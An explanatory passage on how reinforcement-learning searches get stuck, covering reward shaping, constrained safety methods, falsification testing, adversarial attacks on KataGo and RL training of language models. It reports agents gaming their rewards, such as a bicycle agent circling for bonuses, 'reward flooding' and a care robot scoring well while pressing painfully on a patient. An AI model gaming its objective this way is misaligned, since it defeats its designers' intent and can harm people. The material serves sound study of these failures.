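Formal verification would make the last step too slow, taking more than 48 hours on a task that otherwise trains in about two. Marchesini and colleagues instead estimate the range of a network's outputs from a sample of inputs. With 60 samples, the estimated share of violations was within 0.5% of the formal result, but a sample can't prove that a policy never breaks a rule.

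On simulated navigation tasks from the Safety Gym benchmark, run with ten random seeds, the method earned about as much reward as ordinary PPO. Its final cost was close to that of Lagrangian PPO, the most reliable of the three constrained methods tested. Lagrangian PPO often learned to stand still or drive in circles, much like the resting robot. With plain Gaussian noise instead of scaled noise, the search earned less reward than PPO and incurred more cost.

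Safety-Oriented Search needs a simulator to run the copies, and it has to collect unsafe situations before it can learn from them. Its selection rule also limits which local optima it can escape. Suppose the robot's reward is 10v − 4d and collisions count only as a cost. Driving into the obstacle at full speed then earns 10, while the best safe policy earns 7.6. With exact scores, the method would reject every policy that goes round the obstacle, because each one earns less than the collision.

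## When does reward shaping help, and when does it create new traps?

The search methods in the previous section mostly take the task's reward as given. Reward shaping adds terms to that reward to guide learning. Designers use it mainly when the real reward is so rare or so late that an untrained agent hardly ever earns any. The added terms can also trap the agent.

### A bicycle that rode in circles

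In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to balance on a bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal and didn't punish it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. It earned reward on the half of each circle that led towards the goal and lost nothing on the other half.

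Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates the problem with a row of positions and a goal at the right-hand end. Each step gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. Suppose the designer adds 3 for every step to the right. A step right and a step back then give a total reward of 2 − 1 = 1, and the agent can repeat the pair forever, whereas reaching the goal ends the run. If the designer also subtracts 3 for every step to the left, the pair gives −2, the same as without shaping.

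### Shaping that preserves the ranking of policies

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a general rule. The designer gives every situation s a number Φ(s), its potential, such as minus the distance to the goal. For a step from s to s′, the agent receives its usual reward plus

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Over three steps, the discounted extras are

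γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) + γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

Everything cancels except γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). After T steps, the total is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) in the same way, whatever route the agent took.

The second term depends only on the starting situation, which the policy doesn't choose, but the first depends on where the run ends, so it has to vanish. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) gives two conditions, either of which is enough. If runs never end, γ must be below 1 and the potentials bounded, so that γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero. If runs end, the potential must be zero in every terminal situation. Every policy's return then changes by −Φ(s₀), or by the average of −Φ(s₀) if starting situations vary, so the ranking of policies stays the same and no policy can gain by going round in a loop. Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling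 the reward, any other kind of bonus for moving between situations can make a worse policy look best in some task.

Programs often cut runs off after a fixed number of steps H, wherever the agent is. The leftover term γᴴΦ(s_H) then favours policies that end in states with a high potential, as *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) explains. With γ = 0.99, the factor γᴴ is 0.37 after 100 steps and 0.00004 after 1,000, so the bias matters mostly in short runs. The designer can remove it by setting the final potential to zero. But *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) notes that in tasks that give reward only at the goal, all runs that miss the goal then have the same return, however close they came.

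### The landscape keeps its traps

When every run starts in the same state, potential-based shaping changes every policy's return by the same constant. This moves the whole landscape up or down but leaves its slopes, plateaus, cliffs and local optima unchanged, so the shaping doesn't help a hill climber that compares the returns of whole runs.

Even an ideal potential can leave a trap in place. The agent in "When do policies with few parameters have no bad local optima?" took two steps, couldn't tell them apart, and went right with probability p on each. Its return was 10p² + 4(1 − p)², and a search that started near p = 0 got stuck there. Suppose each situation's potential is the highest return still obtainable from it. The potential is then 10 at the start and after a step to the right, 4 after a step to the left, and 0 at the end. Without discounting, the shaped return is 10p² + 4(1 −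 p)² − 10. An agent that always goes left now scores −6, and raising p to 0.1 lowers the score to −6.66, so p = 0 is still a local optimum.

Shaping can change how soon the agent finds out that an action was bad. Without shaping, this agent gets no reward until its second step, but with it, a first step to the left brings an immediate penalty of 6. In general, an ideal potential makes the average shaped reward zero for the best action in each situation and negative for every worse one. An agent that can tell situations apart then needs to look only one step ahead.

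Designers don't know the ideal potential, but they can estimate it. In one of their tests, Ng and colleagues used a grid world where each step gave a reward of −1 and moves succeeded 80% of the time. As the potential, they used minus the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8, which roughly predicts the total reward over the remaining steps.

Some learners keep a table of estimated action values and update it after every step. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) showed that, for these learners, shaping has the same effect as filling the table with the potentials at the start instead of zeros. The learner behaves identically in both cases, as long as its choices depend only on the differences between the values of the available actions. A good potential therefore helps only by giving the learner better starting estimates.

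That can matter a great deal on a plateau. In the chain of situations with a reward only at the far end, the slope of the return was too small to measure. Potential-based shaping would leave the slope just as small, but a learner that updates its estimates after each step would immediately learn that going forward is good. Shaping may also help methods that judge actions from short stretches of a run to cross a real trap, because they don't follow the exact landscape. But to remove the trap from the landscape, the designer has to change the objective, and this can also change which policy is best.

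### Grading the robot's penalty

The robot that crosses a room shows what such a change can achieve. Its return was 10v − 4d for speed v and detour d, minus a penalty of Cv if d was below 0.6, where it hit the obstacle. No value of C taught the search to go round. Now let the penalty shrink as the detour grows:

Cv(1 − d/0.6) for d below 0.6, and zero from there on

| Policy | v | d | Return, C = 20 | Return, C = 5 |
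|---|---|---|---|---|
| At rest | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slow, no detour | 0.1 | 0 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Full speed, no detour | 1 | 0 | −10 | 5 |
| Full speed, slight detour | 1 | 0.1 | −7.07 | 5.43 |
| Full speed, detour just too short | 1 | 0.59 | 7.31 | 7.56 |
| Full speed, sufficient detour | 1 | 0.6 | 7.6 | 7.6 |

With C = 5, a hill climber that starts at rest first improves by speeding up. Once v is above 0.48, a longer detour also helps, and the search continues until it reaches the best policy, full speed with a detour of 0.6. With C = 20, the hill climber still stays at rest.

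Below d = 0.6, the return changes by 10 − C(1 − d/0.6) per unit of speed and by Cv/0.6 − 4 per unit of detour. At rest with no detour, the slope in speed is 10 − C, so the robot starts moving only if C is below 10. At full speed, the slope in detour is C/0.6 − 4, so the robot turns aside only if C is above 0.6 · 4 = 2.4. Between 2.4 and 10, the search reaches the best policy from any starting point, because more speed always raises the return, and at full speed a longer detour does too. The lower limit is the return lost by taking the detour and the upper limit is the return from full speed, so a working range exists whenever crossing safely gives a higher return than standing still.

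The designer can also raise C during the search. If C rises slowly from zero, the robot first learns to drive at full speed into the obstacle. Once C passes 2.4, it learns to go round, and it stays on the safe path if C then rises to 20. The same schedule fails with the all-or-nothing penalty, as in "How do safety constraints trap a search?" With either penalty, the early collisions happen at full speed, so the designer would want to run the early stage in a simulator.

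Grading the penalty also means that barely hitting the obstacle is hardly penalized. With C = 5, a detour of 0.59 still hits the obstacle but returns 7.56, compared with 2.64 under the all-or-nothing penalty. If scores are noisy, a search could easily select this detour over a slightly longer one that avoids the obstacle.

Underestimating the obstacle's size is worse. If the penalty reaches zero at d = 0.5 while the obstacle extends to 0.6, the search settles at 0.5 with a return of 8 and a collision in every run. Extending the penalty to d = 0.7 lowers the final return to 7.2 but leaves a margin for error. A graded penalty is not always enough for harder tasks. Andersson and Doherty's robot received a penalty proportional to the depth of each overlap, and it still collided regularly with moving obstacles.

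### A softer minimum

Transient objectives need a different repair. Their robustness value is the smallest margin over a run, so only the worst instant affects the slope. A soft minimum lets the other instants contribute. For margins m₁ to mₙ it is

softmin = −(1/k) · log Σᵢ e^(−k·mᵢ)

where a larger k gives a closer match to the true minimum. The sum is at least its largest term, e^(−k·min), and at most n times that term. Taking logarithms gives the error bound, which also appears in *Tractable Reinforcement Learning of Signal Temporal Logic Objectives* (2020):

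min − log(n)/k ≤ softmin ≤ min

Each instant contributes to the slope in proportion to e^(−k·mᵢ), so near misses count more than comfortable margins.

In the drone example, the clearances at a wall and a mast were 2a − b and 2b − a, and a hill climber got stuck at a = b = 1. With k = 4, the soft minimum there is 0.827. Raising a to 1.1 increases it to 0.834, because the gain at the wall now counts as well as the loss at the mast. The search can then raise b and move up along the ridge. With k = 10, the same first step lowers the soft minimum from 0.931 to 0.895, so the search is stuck again.

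A long run makes the compromise harder. With 200 instants, the error can be as large as 5.3/k, or 1.3 metres for k = 4. A robot that stays exactly 1 metre from the wall for the whole run would score −0.32, which looks like a collision. Keeping the error below 0.1 metres requires k to be at least 53. At k = 53, an instant with 1 metre more clearance than the worst one has about 10⁻²³ times its influence, so the search again follows a single instant. Designers often start with a small k and increase it during training, which *STLCG++* (2025) describes as common practice in deep learning.

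The direction of the error matters for safety. The soft minimum above never exceeds the true minimum, so a positive score guarantees that the run kept its margin. *STLCCP* (2023) uses a version that replaces the sum with an average, which can overestimate the minimum by up to log(n)/k. Suppose a robot overlaps an obstacle by half a metre at one of 200 instants and stays 6 metres away at the other 199. With k = 4, this version scores the run at about +0.82, even though the robot collided.

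"Eventually" requirements have the opposite problem, because they use a maximum, which the soft maximum overestimates. *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control* (2020) therefore uses underestimates for both the minimum and the maximum, so a positive score means the whole requirement is met. With any of these formulas, a designer can use the smooth score for the search and the exact score to judge the final policy.

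### A penalty that begins before the limit

Constrained methods can also apply penalties gradually. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, 2025) argues that many penalty methods act only after a policy has exceeded its cost budget, and that the sudden change makes training unstable. Its method, IP3O (Incrementally Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization), gives the policy a small bonus for staying below the budget, which changes smoothly into a penalty above the budget.

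Let x be the estimated cost minus the budget. IP3O adds η times the following function to the loss that PPO minimises:

- x, if x is zero or more
- α(e^(x/α) − 1), if x is negative

The bonus never exceeds ηα, which keeps the policy from pursuing safety at the expense of everything else. For α = 0.5, the pressure to reduce cost falls from full strength at the limit to 37% half a unit below it and 2% two units below it. The penalty therefore rises with the policy's cost, not with training time.

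Hazra and colleagues compared IP3O with eight other constrained methods on three sets of simulated robot tasks, using η = 20, a budget of 25 and 2.5 million training steps. IP3O had the fewest violations overall with α = 0.5 on running robots and α = 1 on a set of tasks for balls and cars. Two of the other methods got higher rewards on two of the running robots, but they exceeded the budget. With α = 0.1 on navigation tasks, IP3O got much higher rewards but often exceeded the budget. Hazra and colleagues show these results as curves and don't give the number of random seeds, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge.

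They also state a theorem that IP3O has the same solutions as the constrained problem if η is at least as large as the best Lagrange multiplier. A simple case contradicts this. Suppose each extra unit of cost earns 2 units of reward, so the multiplier is 2, and let x be the cost minus the budget of 25. With η = 20 and α = 0.5, lowering the cost adds more bonus than it loses in reward until 20e^(x/0.5) = 2, which gives x = −1.15. The search therefore settles at a cost of 23.85 instead of using the whole budget. Their appendix acknowledges that the bonus limits the reward in this way, and a second theorem bounds the error.

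IP3O's penalty varies smoothly with cost, but this doesn't help when small policy changes don't affect the cost. Suppose the two-parameter robot has an all-or-nothing collision cost, a budget of 0.1, and a reward of 10 per unit of speed. With α = 0.5, the penalty's slope at rest is 20e^(−0.2), or about 16.4, which exceeds the reward, so the robot doesn't move. With α = 0.1, the slope is only 7.4, so the robot creeps into the obstacle at a speed of about 0.03 and never learns to go round it.

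### Rewards written by language models

Several systems now have a language model write the reward as code, then revise the code based on the results of training a policy with it. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested such rewards in small grid worlds, with ten random seeds per condition. In one task, the agent had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It succeeded in 2.3% of runs without shaping and in 97.6% with rewards that the language model had revised after short trial runs.

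In another task, where the agent had to get past lava, the success rate was 64.4% without shaping and 38.2% with a shaping reward written in one attempt. Revising the reward raised it to 54.4%. One of the two most common faults was "reward flooding", in which the agent accumulates bonuses without completing the task, much as in the bicycle example. The other was misunderstanding what the program's variables meant.

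It is less clear that the revision itself caused the improvement. Wang and colleagues also tested a one-shot prompt that included the same description of the program and the same warnings about common faults. They compared it with revision on two tasks, using three language models. None of the six differences was statistically reliable after they corrected for the number of comparisons.

A language model could also write a potential instead of an unrestricted reward. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) does this with a model that also processes images. A badly wrong potential may slow learning, but it doesn't change the ranking of policies. Getting the potential right doesn't change the landscape's local optima.

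The best reward may also depend on how skilled the policy already is. *RHyVE* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared candidate rewards by briefly training copies of the same policy with each. The rankings were unreliable while the policy was weak. In a simulated task with a robot arm and a cabinet, training with the true sparse objective from the start gave an average success of 0.22 at its peak and 0.02 at the end. A short warm-up with a more generous reward, followed by a switch to the true objective, raised these figures to 0.39 and 0.16. Doubling the warm-up reduced them to 0.23 and 0.09. The warm-up reward can guide early learning without determining the final objective, but Wu and colleagues found no schedule that suited every set of rewards.

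The search for a good reward can itself stall. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compared six automatic methods and found diminishing returns from further revisions, probably because later rounds mostly adjusted the weights of existing terms. *R²E* (2026) interprets such plateaus as local optima in the space of reward functions. Its method keeps a pool of the best rewards and uses a language model in a dedicated role to propose different ones. It continued to improve on tasks where competing methods had levelled off.

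A higher score doesn't show that the policy behaves as intended. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of the researchers watched recordings of trained policies. On simulated humanoid walking and crawling tasks, nine of 67 policies reached at least 75% of the benchmark's reference reward, and the two researchers judged all nine unnatural. The reference reward was partly at fault, since hand-written policies that hopped while facing backwards or rocked in place scored about as well.

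The researchers also examined a robot trained to scratch a patient's itch. Its policy scored well on the reference reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. Contact force is hard to see in a video, and on this group of care tasks the raters' judgments of success agreed only weakly with the benchmark scores (a correlation of 0.36). A vision model that scores policies from images would probably have the same difficulty unless it also received the force measurements.

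## What does it show when a search for failures finds none?

Before deployment, engineers test the trained policy by keeping its parameters fixed and searching for conditions that make it fail, such as a starting position, a gust of wind or a sequence of pedal movements. This second search has its own landscape, in which each point is a set of conditions and the height is the robustness value of the resulting run. If the search gets stuck in a valley above zero, a faulty policy looks safe.

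### The falsification loop

Song, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI*, describe the standard procedure, which needs only a simulator and a written requirement:

1. Describe the conditions by a fixed list of numbers, such as the throttle position at seven moments of a 50-second drive.
2. Choose values for these numbers and simulate a run with the policy unchanged.
3. Compute the robustness value of the run.
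4. If it is negative, stop and return the conditions as a counterexample.
5. Otherwise, give all the values and scores so far to an optimiser, such as simulated annealing or CMA-ES, which proposes the next values.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the budget of simulations runs out, then report that the search found no violation.

A counterexample proves that the policy can fail in the simulator, no matter how the search found it, and anyone can replay it. When a search finds no failures, how much that shows depends on how good the search was at finding them.

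Suppose a drone has to fly past a wall in a crosswind of 0 to 10 metres per second. Its clearance is 1 metre without wind, falls to 0.2 metres at a wind speed of 3, and rises to 1.5 metres at 6. The clearance stays at 1.5 metres for all stronger winds except those between 9.0 and 9.1, which blow the drone into the wall. A hill climber that minimizes clearance ends at 3 with a near miss if it starts below 6, and almost always starts on a plateau if it starts above 6. If no test falls between 9.0 and 9.1, a second drone with the same clearances but no fatal winds would produce the same results, and repeating the search from the same starting points wouldn't reveal the difference.

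The list of numbers in step 1 also limits what the search can find. If the policy fails only when a driver taps the brake for half a second, but the simulated pedal can change direction only every eight seconds, no optimiser will find the failure.

### Nine industrial systems

Song and colleagues applied the loop to nine simulated systems, including driver assistance, a chemical reactor and an engine's fuel control. Each came with a traditional controller, and the researchers trained neural network controllers to replace it. They used four search algorithms from two standard tools. They took CMA-ES and global Nelder–Mead, which moves a small group of test points towards lower scores, from Breach. They took simulated annealing and SOAR, which restarts adaptively, from S-TaLiRo. They ran each algorithm 30 times on each controller, with up to 300 simulations per run.

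The table shows how many of the 30 attempts broke the main safety requirement for the reactor and for the fuel control. For the fuel control, the requirement was to keep the air-to-fuel ratio within 20% of its target. The learned controllers are named after their training methods.

| Controller | Nelder–Mead | CMA-ES | Annealing | SOAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor, traditional | 28 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
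| Reactor, DDPG, PPO and TD3 (each) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fuel, traditional | 0 | 0 | 9 | 11 |
| Fuel, PPO | 30 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Fuel, A2C | 30 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Fuel, DDPG | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The fuel results show that which controller looks safer can depend on the search tool. S-TaLiRo found failures in the traditional fuel controller but none in the three learned ones, while Breach found failures in two of the learned controllers but none in the traditional one. So although the learned controllers look much safer than the traditional one on the reactor, it is premature to conclude that they are.

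Annealing and SOAR used 18,000 simulations on the PPO fuel controller without finding a failure, while Nelder–Mead found one in about seven on average. Seven simulations give an optimiser few scores to guide its search, so the difference probably comes more from where each algorithm starts than from how it descends.

Each algorithm failed to break at least one controller that another algorithm broke. Song and colleagues conclude that existing testing methods aren't effective enough for learned controllers. But the same methods broke three of the four learned lane-keeping controllers in at least 28 of 30 attempts, and both learned parking controllers on the first simulation. None of the four algorithms broke the learned reactor controllers, which is better evidence that those controllers are sound than one empty search would be. They may be sound, or they may have failures that all four algorithms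 tend to miss, and we can't tell which from this experiment.

### When the score misleads the tester

An optimiser can do worse than random testing on a plateau. Ernst, Zhang and Sedwards (2018), in *Fast Falsification of Hybrid Systems using Probabilistically Adaptive Input*, tested a simulated car with the requirement that its speed be above 40 whenever it is in fourth gear. The robustness value is infinite until the car reaches fourth gear, so it can't guide the search before then. With up to 300 simulations per attempt, random inputs found a violation in 49 of 50 attempts and CMA-ES in only six. Both methods always found a violation of a similar requirement about third gear. Running some random tests alongside the optimiser is therefore a safeguard that needs little extra computation.

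Ernst and colleagues' method succeeded in all 50 attempts at both requirements. It builds the input one time segment at a time. For each segment, it tends to try the extreme values first, such as full throttle or none, then the midpoint, then the quarters. About half of its choices are made without regard to the score, and the rest continue from the beginnings that have led to the lowest scores. On a fuel-control requirement, it succeeded every time and needed 3.9 simulations on average, whereas CMA-ES succeeded in 41 attempts and random inputs in 15. Ernst and colleagues think the method works because many of these problems have plenty of failing inputs. It should help less if failures are rare and require precise values.

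Coverage guidance addresses the same problem by tracking where tests have been run. Ernst and colleagues describe a 2017 method that divides the possible inputs into regions and uses a measure of coverage to balance unexplored regions against promising ones. The tester can also see from this record what remains untested, which is usually most of the space. Dividing each of ten inputs into three ranges gives 59,049 regions. 300 simulations can visit at most about 0.5% of them, and a single test in a region can miss a narrow failure there.

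### Going downhill faster

When annealing finds a near miss, it may not get any lower because its next steps are random. Yaghoubi and Fainekos (2018), in *Local Descent for Temporal Logic Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems (Extended Technical Report)*, add a calculated descent. Since the score depends on one critical instant, they work out how each input affects the system's state s at that instant. They then change the inputs u by

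Δu = −c · (∂s/∂u)ᵀ · ∇G

where G is the distance from s to the unsafe region and c is a small step size. This needs the system's equations. The system may switch between modes, as a gearbox does, but the calculation holds only for nearby runs that go through the same sequence of modes.

The test problem was a vehicle with two off-centre thrusters that had to reach a goal and avoid two unsafe areas. The requirement to break was "the mission never succeeds", so any violation would be a successful route. The search had 24 numbers to choose and 100 simulations per attempt. Annealing alone succeeded in four of 150 attempts, and annealing with descent in 16. Once annealing had found a run with a fairly low score, the success rate was 39% with descent and 13% without it. The problem has solutions, but even the better method found none in 134 of 150 attempts.

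### Searching a model of the system

Another remedy is to learn a fast imitation of the system, called a surrogate, and look for failures there. In *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Kundu, Gon and Ray (2025) simulate random runs and train a neural network or a decision tree to predict them. If they use a neural network, they can apply existing attack tools to it to find inputs that should cause a failure. They then run each candidate on the actual system. If the system doesn't fail, they exclude that candidate and search again, until they find a real failure or run out of time.

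FReaK, a competing tool, fits a linear model instead, so it can calculate which inputs bring the model closest to a violation. In the 2025 edition of an annual competition for falsification tools, surrogate methods gave the best result on all 21 requirements that a later study re-examined, and FReaK was best on 20 of them. For each requirement, the winning tool found a failure in all ten of its runs.

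A search that uses a surrogate model can miss a failure that none of the surrogate's training runs came near, because the surrogate may predict safe behaviour there too. Running the search's candidates on the actual system exposes false alarms, but it can't reveal failures that weren't among the candidates.

### Language models as testers

The later study, *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, September 2026), replaces the optimiser with a language model. The prompt contains the requirement, the names and ranges of the inputs, and the ten most recent tests with their scores. It also gives the system's outputs over time and at the critical instant. The model replies with one new set of inputs, and the loop continues.

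With GPT-5 mini, the method ranked first, or tied for first, on 14 of the 21 requirements. It broke six of them on the first simulation in every run. A numerical optimiser knows nothing before its first test, but a language model can infer from the words "throttle", "brake" and "speed" that full throttle with no braking makes a car go fast. The names made a clear difference in a test with a smaller model, GPT-5 nano. When the prompt only numbered the inputs, breaking a speed limit took 25.2 simulations on average and one run in ten failed. With the names and the requirement in the prompt, it took 1.4 and always succeeded. (Some of these benchmarks have been public for a decade, so the models may also have met them in training.)

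The table shows how many of ten runs succeeded, with the average number of simulations in the successful runs in brackets. Runs with the language model were limited to 100 simulations, and the others to 1,500.

| Requirement | Random inputs | FReaK | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car: speed limit | 0 | 10 (4.8) | 10 (1.0) |
| Car: first of four gear rules | 1 (923) | 10 (8.7) | 0 |
| Car: last of four gear rules | 3 (932) | 10 (2.4) | 0 |
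| Neural network controller | 10 (38.6) | 10 (2.0) | 1 (97) |
| Chasing cars, fourth rule | 0 | 10 (176.7) | 5 (58.6) |
| Steam condenser | 0 | 10 (45.1) | 0 |

FReaK found violations of four requirements every time, but the language model found none. FReaK needed fewer than 50 simulations on average for each requirement, though a larger budget might have helped the language model. Two of the requirements concern gears, which change in whole steps, so the score stays on a plateau. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, using a language model to explore and a numerical optimiser to make fine adjustments.

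### What 300 clean tests establish

Random testing is often a poor way to find failures, but an empty result from it has a definite meaning. By the same arithmetic as for restarts, a policy that fails with probability p in each independent random test gets through n tests without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p for which this is still at least 5% is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After 300 random tests without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.99%. The drone's fatal winds make up exactly 1% of the range, and 300 random winds would miss them 4.9% of the time.

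For large n, the bound is close to 3/n. To show that a policy fails less than once in a million runs, a tester needs about three million clean tests. Ten clean tests, a common number in research papers, are consistent with a failure rate as high as 26%.

The formula doesn't apply to 300 tests chosen by an optimiser, because each choice depends on earlier scores. Suppose a search starts from ten random points and takes 29 further steps from each. Only ten of its 300 simulations, the starting points, are independent draws, so the formula gives 26% again. The other 290 may all lie in the same few valleys. A tester who knows how likely the search was to choose each test can sometimes correct for this by weighting the results, but ordinary hill climbing doesn't provide those probabilities.

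The bound also holds only for the distribution from which the tester drew the conditions. In the competition, random inputs never broke the car's speed limit in ten runs of 1,500 simulations, which puts the failure rate for such inputs below 0.02%. The language model broke the limit on its first attempt by holding the throttle fully open. Random inputs missed this failure because seven independent random throttle positions are almost never all near the maximum. A real driver might well hold the throttle open, so the failure rate on a road could be very different from the rate measured with random pedal movements. To estimate the rate in actual use, testers need to sample conditions as they will occur. They also need to search separately for worst cases if someone might cause them deliberately.

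### Opponents that learn

By 2022 the Go program KataGo played far better than any human. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and others kept its network fixed and trained a second program, the adversary, by rewarding it for beating KataGo. In effect they ran the falsification loop with a policy instead of a list of inputs, so the adversary could respond to each of KataGo's moves.

The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it played Go badly and lost to human amateurs. Its most effective strategy was to let KataGo form a large ring of stones and then surround the ring. KataGo didn't detect the danger until it was too late to save the stones. Human experts learned to use the strategy without a computer's help, and it also worked against other leading programs. KataGo had trained on millions of games against itself, but evidently hadn't learned to handle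 this situation.

In 2024 Tom Tseng and others tested three ways to defend KataGo: training it on positions constructed to resemble the attack, repeating rounds of attack and retraining, and using a different type of neural network. Some of these stopped the known adversaries, but none withstood new adversaries trained against the defended program. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the ring attack. A tester who had tried only the old adversaries would have found few failures and concluded that the weakness was repaired.

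### Training on the failures

Retraining can still help in control problems, where the conditions don't adapt to the policy. In 2021 Briti Gangopadhyay and Pallab Dasgupta published a method for refining a trained policy with counterexamples. It uses Bayesian optimisation to search for failing runs, then adjusts the policy with gradient steps aimed at the points of failure, to leave the rest of its behaviour largely intact. This repairs the failures the search finds. If the next search finds none, the tester again has an empty result from an adaptive search.

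*SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, July 2026) uses random tests for the final check instead. As in Cao and colleagues' quadrotor method, evolution strategies train the policy on a set of scenarios, and any new random scenarios that the policy fails are added to the set before training resumes. A policy that passes is certified, with 99% confidence, to break a safety limit or miss its guaranteed return in at most 1% of scenarios. The loop may never produce a certified policy, because the tests can keep finding new failures or the search for a policy can get stuck in a local optimum. The method therefore also needs a limit on computing time.

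Curcio and colleagues first applied the random test to 25 published policies for four simulated walking robots, checking only whether the robot stayed in a healthy state. Six passed, but none of the four humanoid policies did. Their own method then produced passing policies for all four robots. The humanoid's guaranteed return was 12,240, higher than the average returns reported for ten competing methods, though several of those did better on the other robots. Training the humanoid took 16.6 hours on up to 1,000 processor cores, or roughly 10,900 core-hours. The competing methods whose training times they report needed at most about 20 hours on one graphics card.

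The certificate has to account for the policies that failed before one passed. If a tester checks 100 unsafe policies, each with a 1% chance of passing by luck, at least one will probably pass. The proof covers only a single test. A single test at this level needs 459 scenarios without a failure, but Curcio and colleagues required well over 1,000. A policy that fails in 1% of scenarios has about a 4 in 100,000 chance of passing 1,000 of them, so the chance that any of 100 such policies would pass is below 0.5%.

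Curcio and colleagues write that their humanoid never falls, whatever its initial state. The certificate supports a weaker claim, because up to 1% of starting states could still make it fall. It also covers only scenarios drawn from the simulator's distribution, and in the basic tests only the starting state varied. When the researchers added 1% noise to the sensors and motors, they trained and certified new policies, and the humanoid's guaranteed return dropped to 10,978. The first certificate didn't cover that noise, and neither covers a real robot or a person trying to trip it.

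## Do language models get stuck in the same ways?

A language model is also a policy, and developers train it with descendants of the algorithms that train simulated robots, so its training can run into plateaus, cliffs and local optima. The evidence on sampling plateaus, shrinking randomness and evolution strategies concerns capability, mostly measured as accuracy on mathematics problems. The evidence on safety comes from separate research on refusals, the "safety basin" and emergent misalignment.

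### A policy over tokens

Language models write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) describes this process in the usual framework. The situation s is the text so far, and an action a is the next token or a marker that ends the answer. The model gives every possible token a probability π(a | s), and the chosen token is added to the text to form the next situation. A run is one complete answer, and the reward comes only at the end.

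A language model has already learned to imitate a huge amount of text, so reinforcement learning starts from a capable policy. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. Training then changes the weights to make the tokens in rewarded answers more likely.

A common method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It samples several answers to the same prompt and, as Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, write it, gives answer i the advantage

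A(i) = (r(i) − r̄) / s

where r(i) is the answer's reward, and r̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one answer in eight is correct, its advantage is 2.65 and the others get −0.38. Every token in an answer receives the same advantage, and a clipped objective like PPO's limits the size of the update.

### When every answer scores the same

If all eight answers are wrong, or all eight are right, every reward equals the mean and the group gives no signal. When the model solves a problem 1% of the time, 92% of groups are all wrong, and when it solves a problem 99% of the time, 92% are all right. At a success rate of 50%, fewer than 1% of groups are all wrong or all right. GRPO therefore learns mainly from problems of medium difficulty. DAPO, a 2025 variant, skips groups that are all wrong or all right and samples other prompts. This saves computation, but the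 model still learns nothing from problems it never solves.

Long answers can make success very rare. If a solution depends on 20 choices, each with a 50% chance of being right, its probability is about one in a million. By the formula used earlier for restarts, the chance that it appears at least once in 16,000 samples is about 1.6%, and a 95% chance requires about three million samples. The search is then effectively on a plateau, even though the exact return has a slope. Pretraining helps by making many useful answers much more likely than this before reinforcement learning begins. The same arithmetic applies to harmful behaviour, so if a model does something dangerous in one answer out of a million, training on 16,000 samples will most likely never penalise it.

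### Entropy collapse

In language models, the entropy that an entropy bonus is meant to keep up often falls steeply early in reinforcement learning. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, fitted a formula to the relation between entropy H and benchmark performance R:

R = −a · e^H + b

Here a and b are fitted constants. Entropy can't fall below zero, so performance can't exceed b − a. With a = 0.4, b = 0.9 and a starting entropy of 0.3, accuracy starts at 36% and can't rise above 50%. Once entropy has fallen by 73%, the model has made 76% of the possible gain. According to a blog summary of *The Entropy Mechanism* (2025), the paper's runs had reached the same two percentages after 200 steps, about a twelfth of training. The experiments covered 11 models.

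The cause lies in which tokens earn the reward. For a simple softmax policy, a small update with step size η changes the entropy in situation s by about

−η · Cov(log π(a | s), π(a | s) · A(s, a))

where Cov is the covariance over the policy's possible actions. Suppose a model uses one method 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. If the common method earns more, training makes it even more common and entropy falls. If the rare method earns more, entropy rises. Pretrained models tend to favour good answers already, so the covariance is mostly positive.

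Cui and colleagues propose two remedies that restrict updates on the tokens with the highest covariance. Clip-Cov limits the updates themselves, and KL-Cov adds a penalty for changing those tokens' probabilities. verl's *Recipe* (2025), a guide to running the methods, gives average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks. A model with 7 billion parameters scored 38.6 with GRPO, 40.4 with Clip-Cov and 40.6 with KL-Cov. A model with 32 billion scored 45.8, 50.3 and 52.2 respectively.

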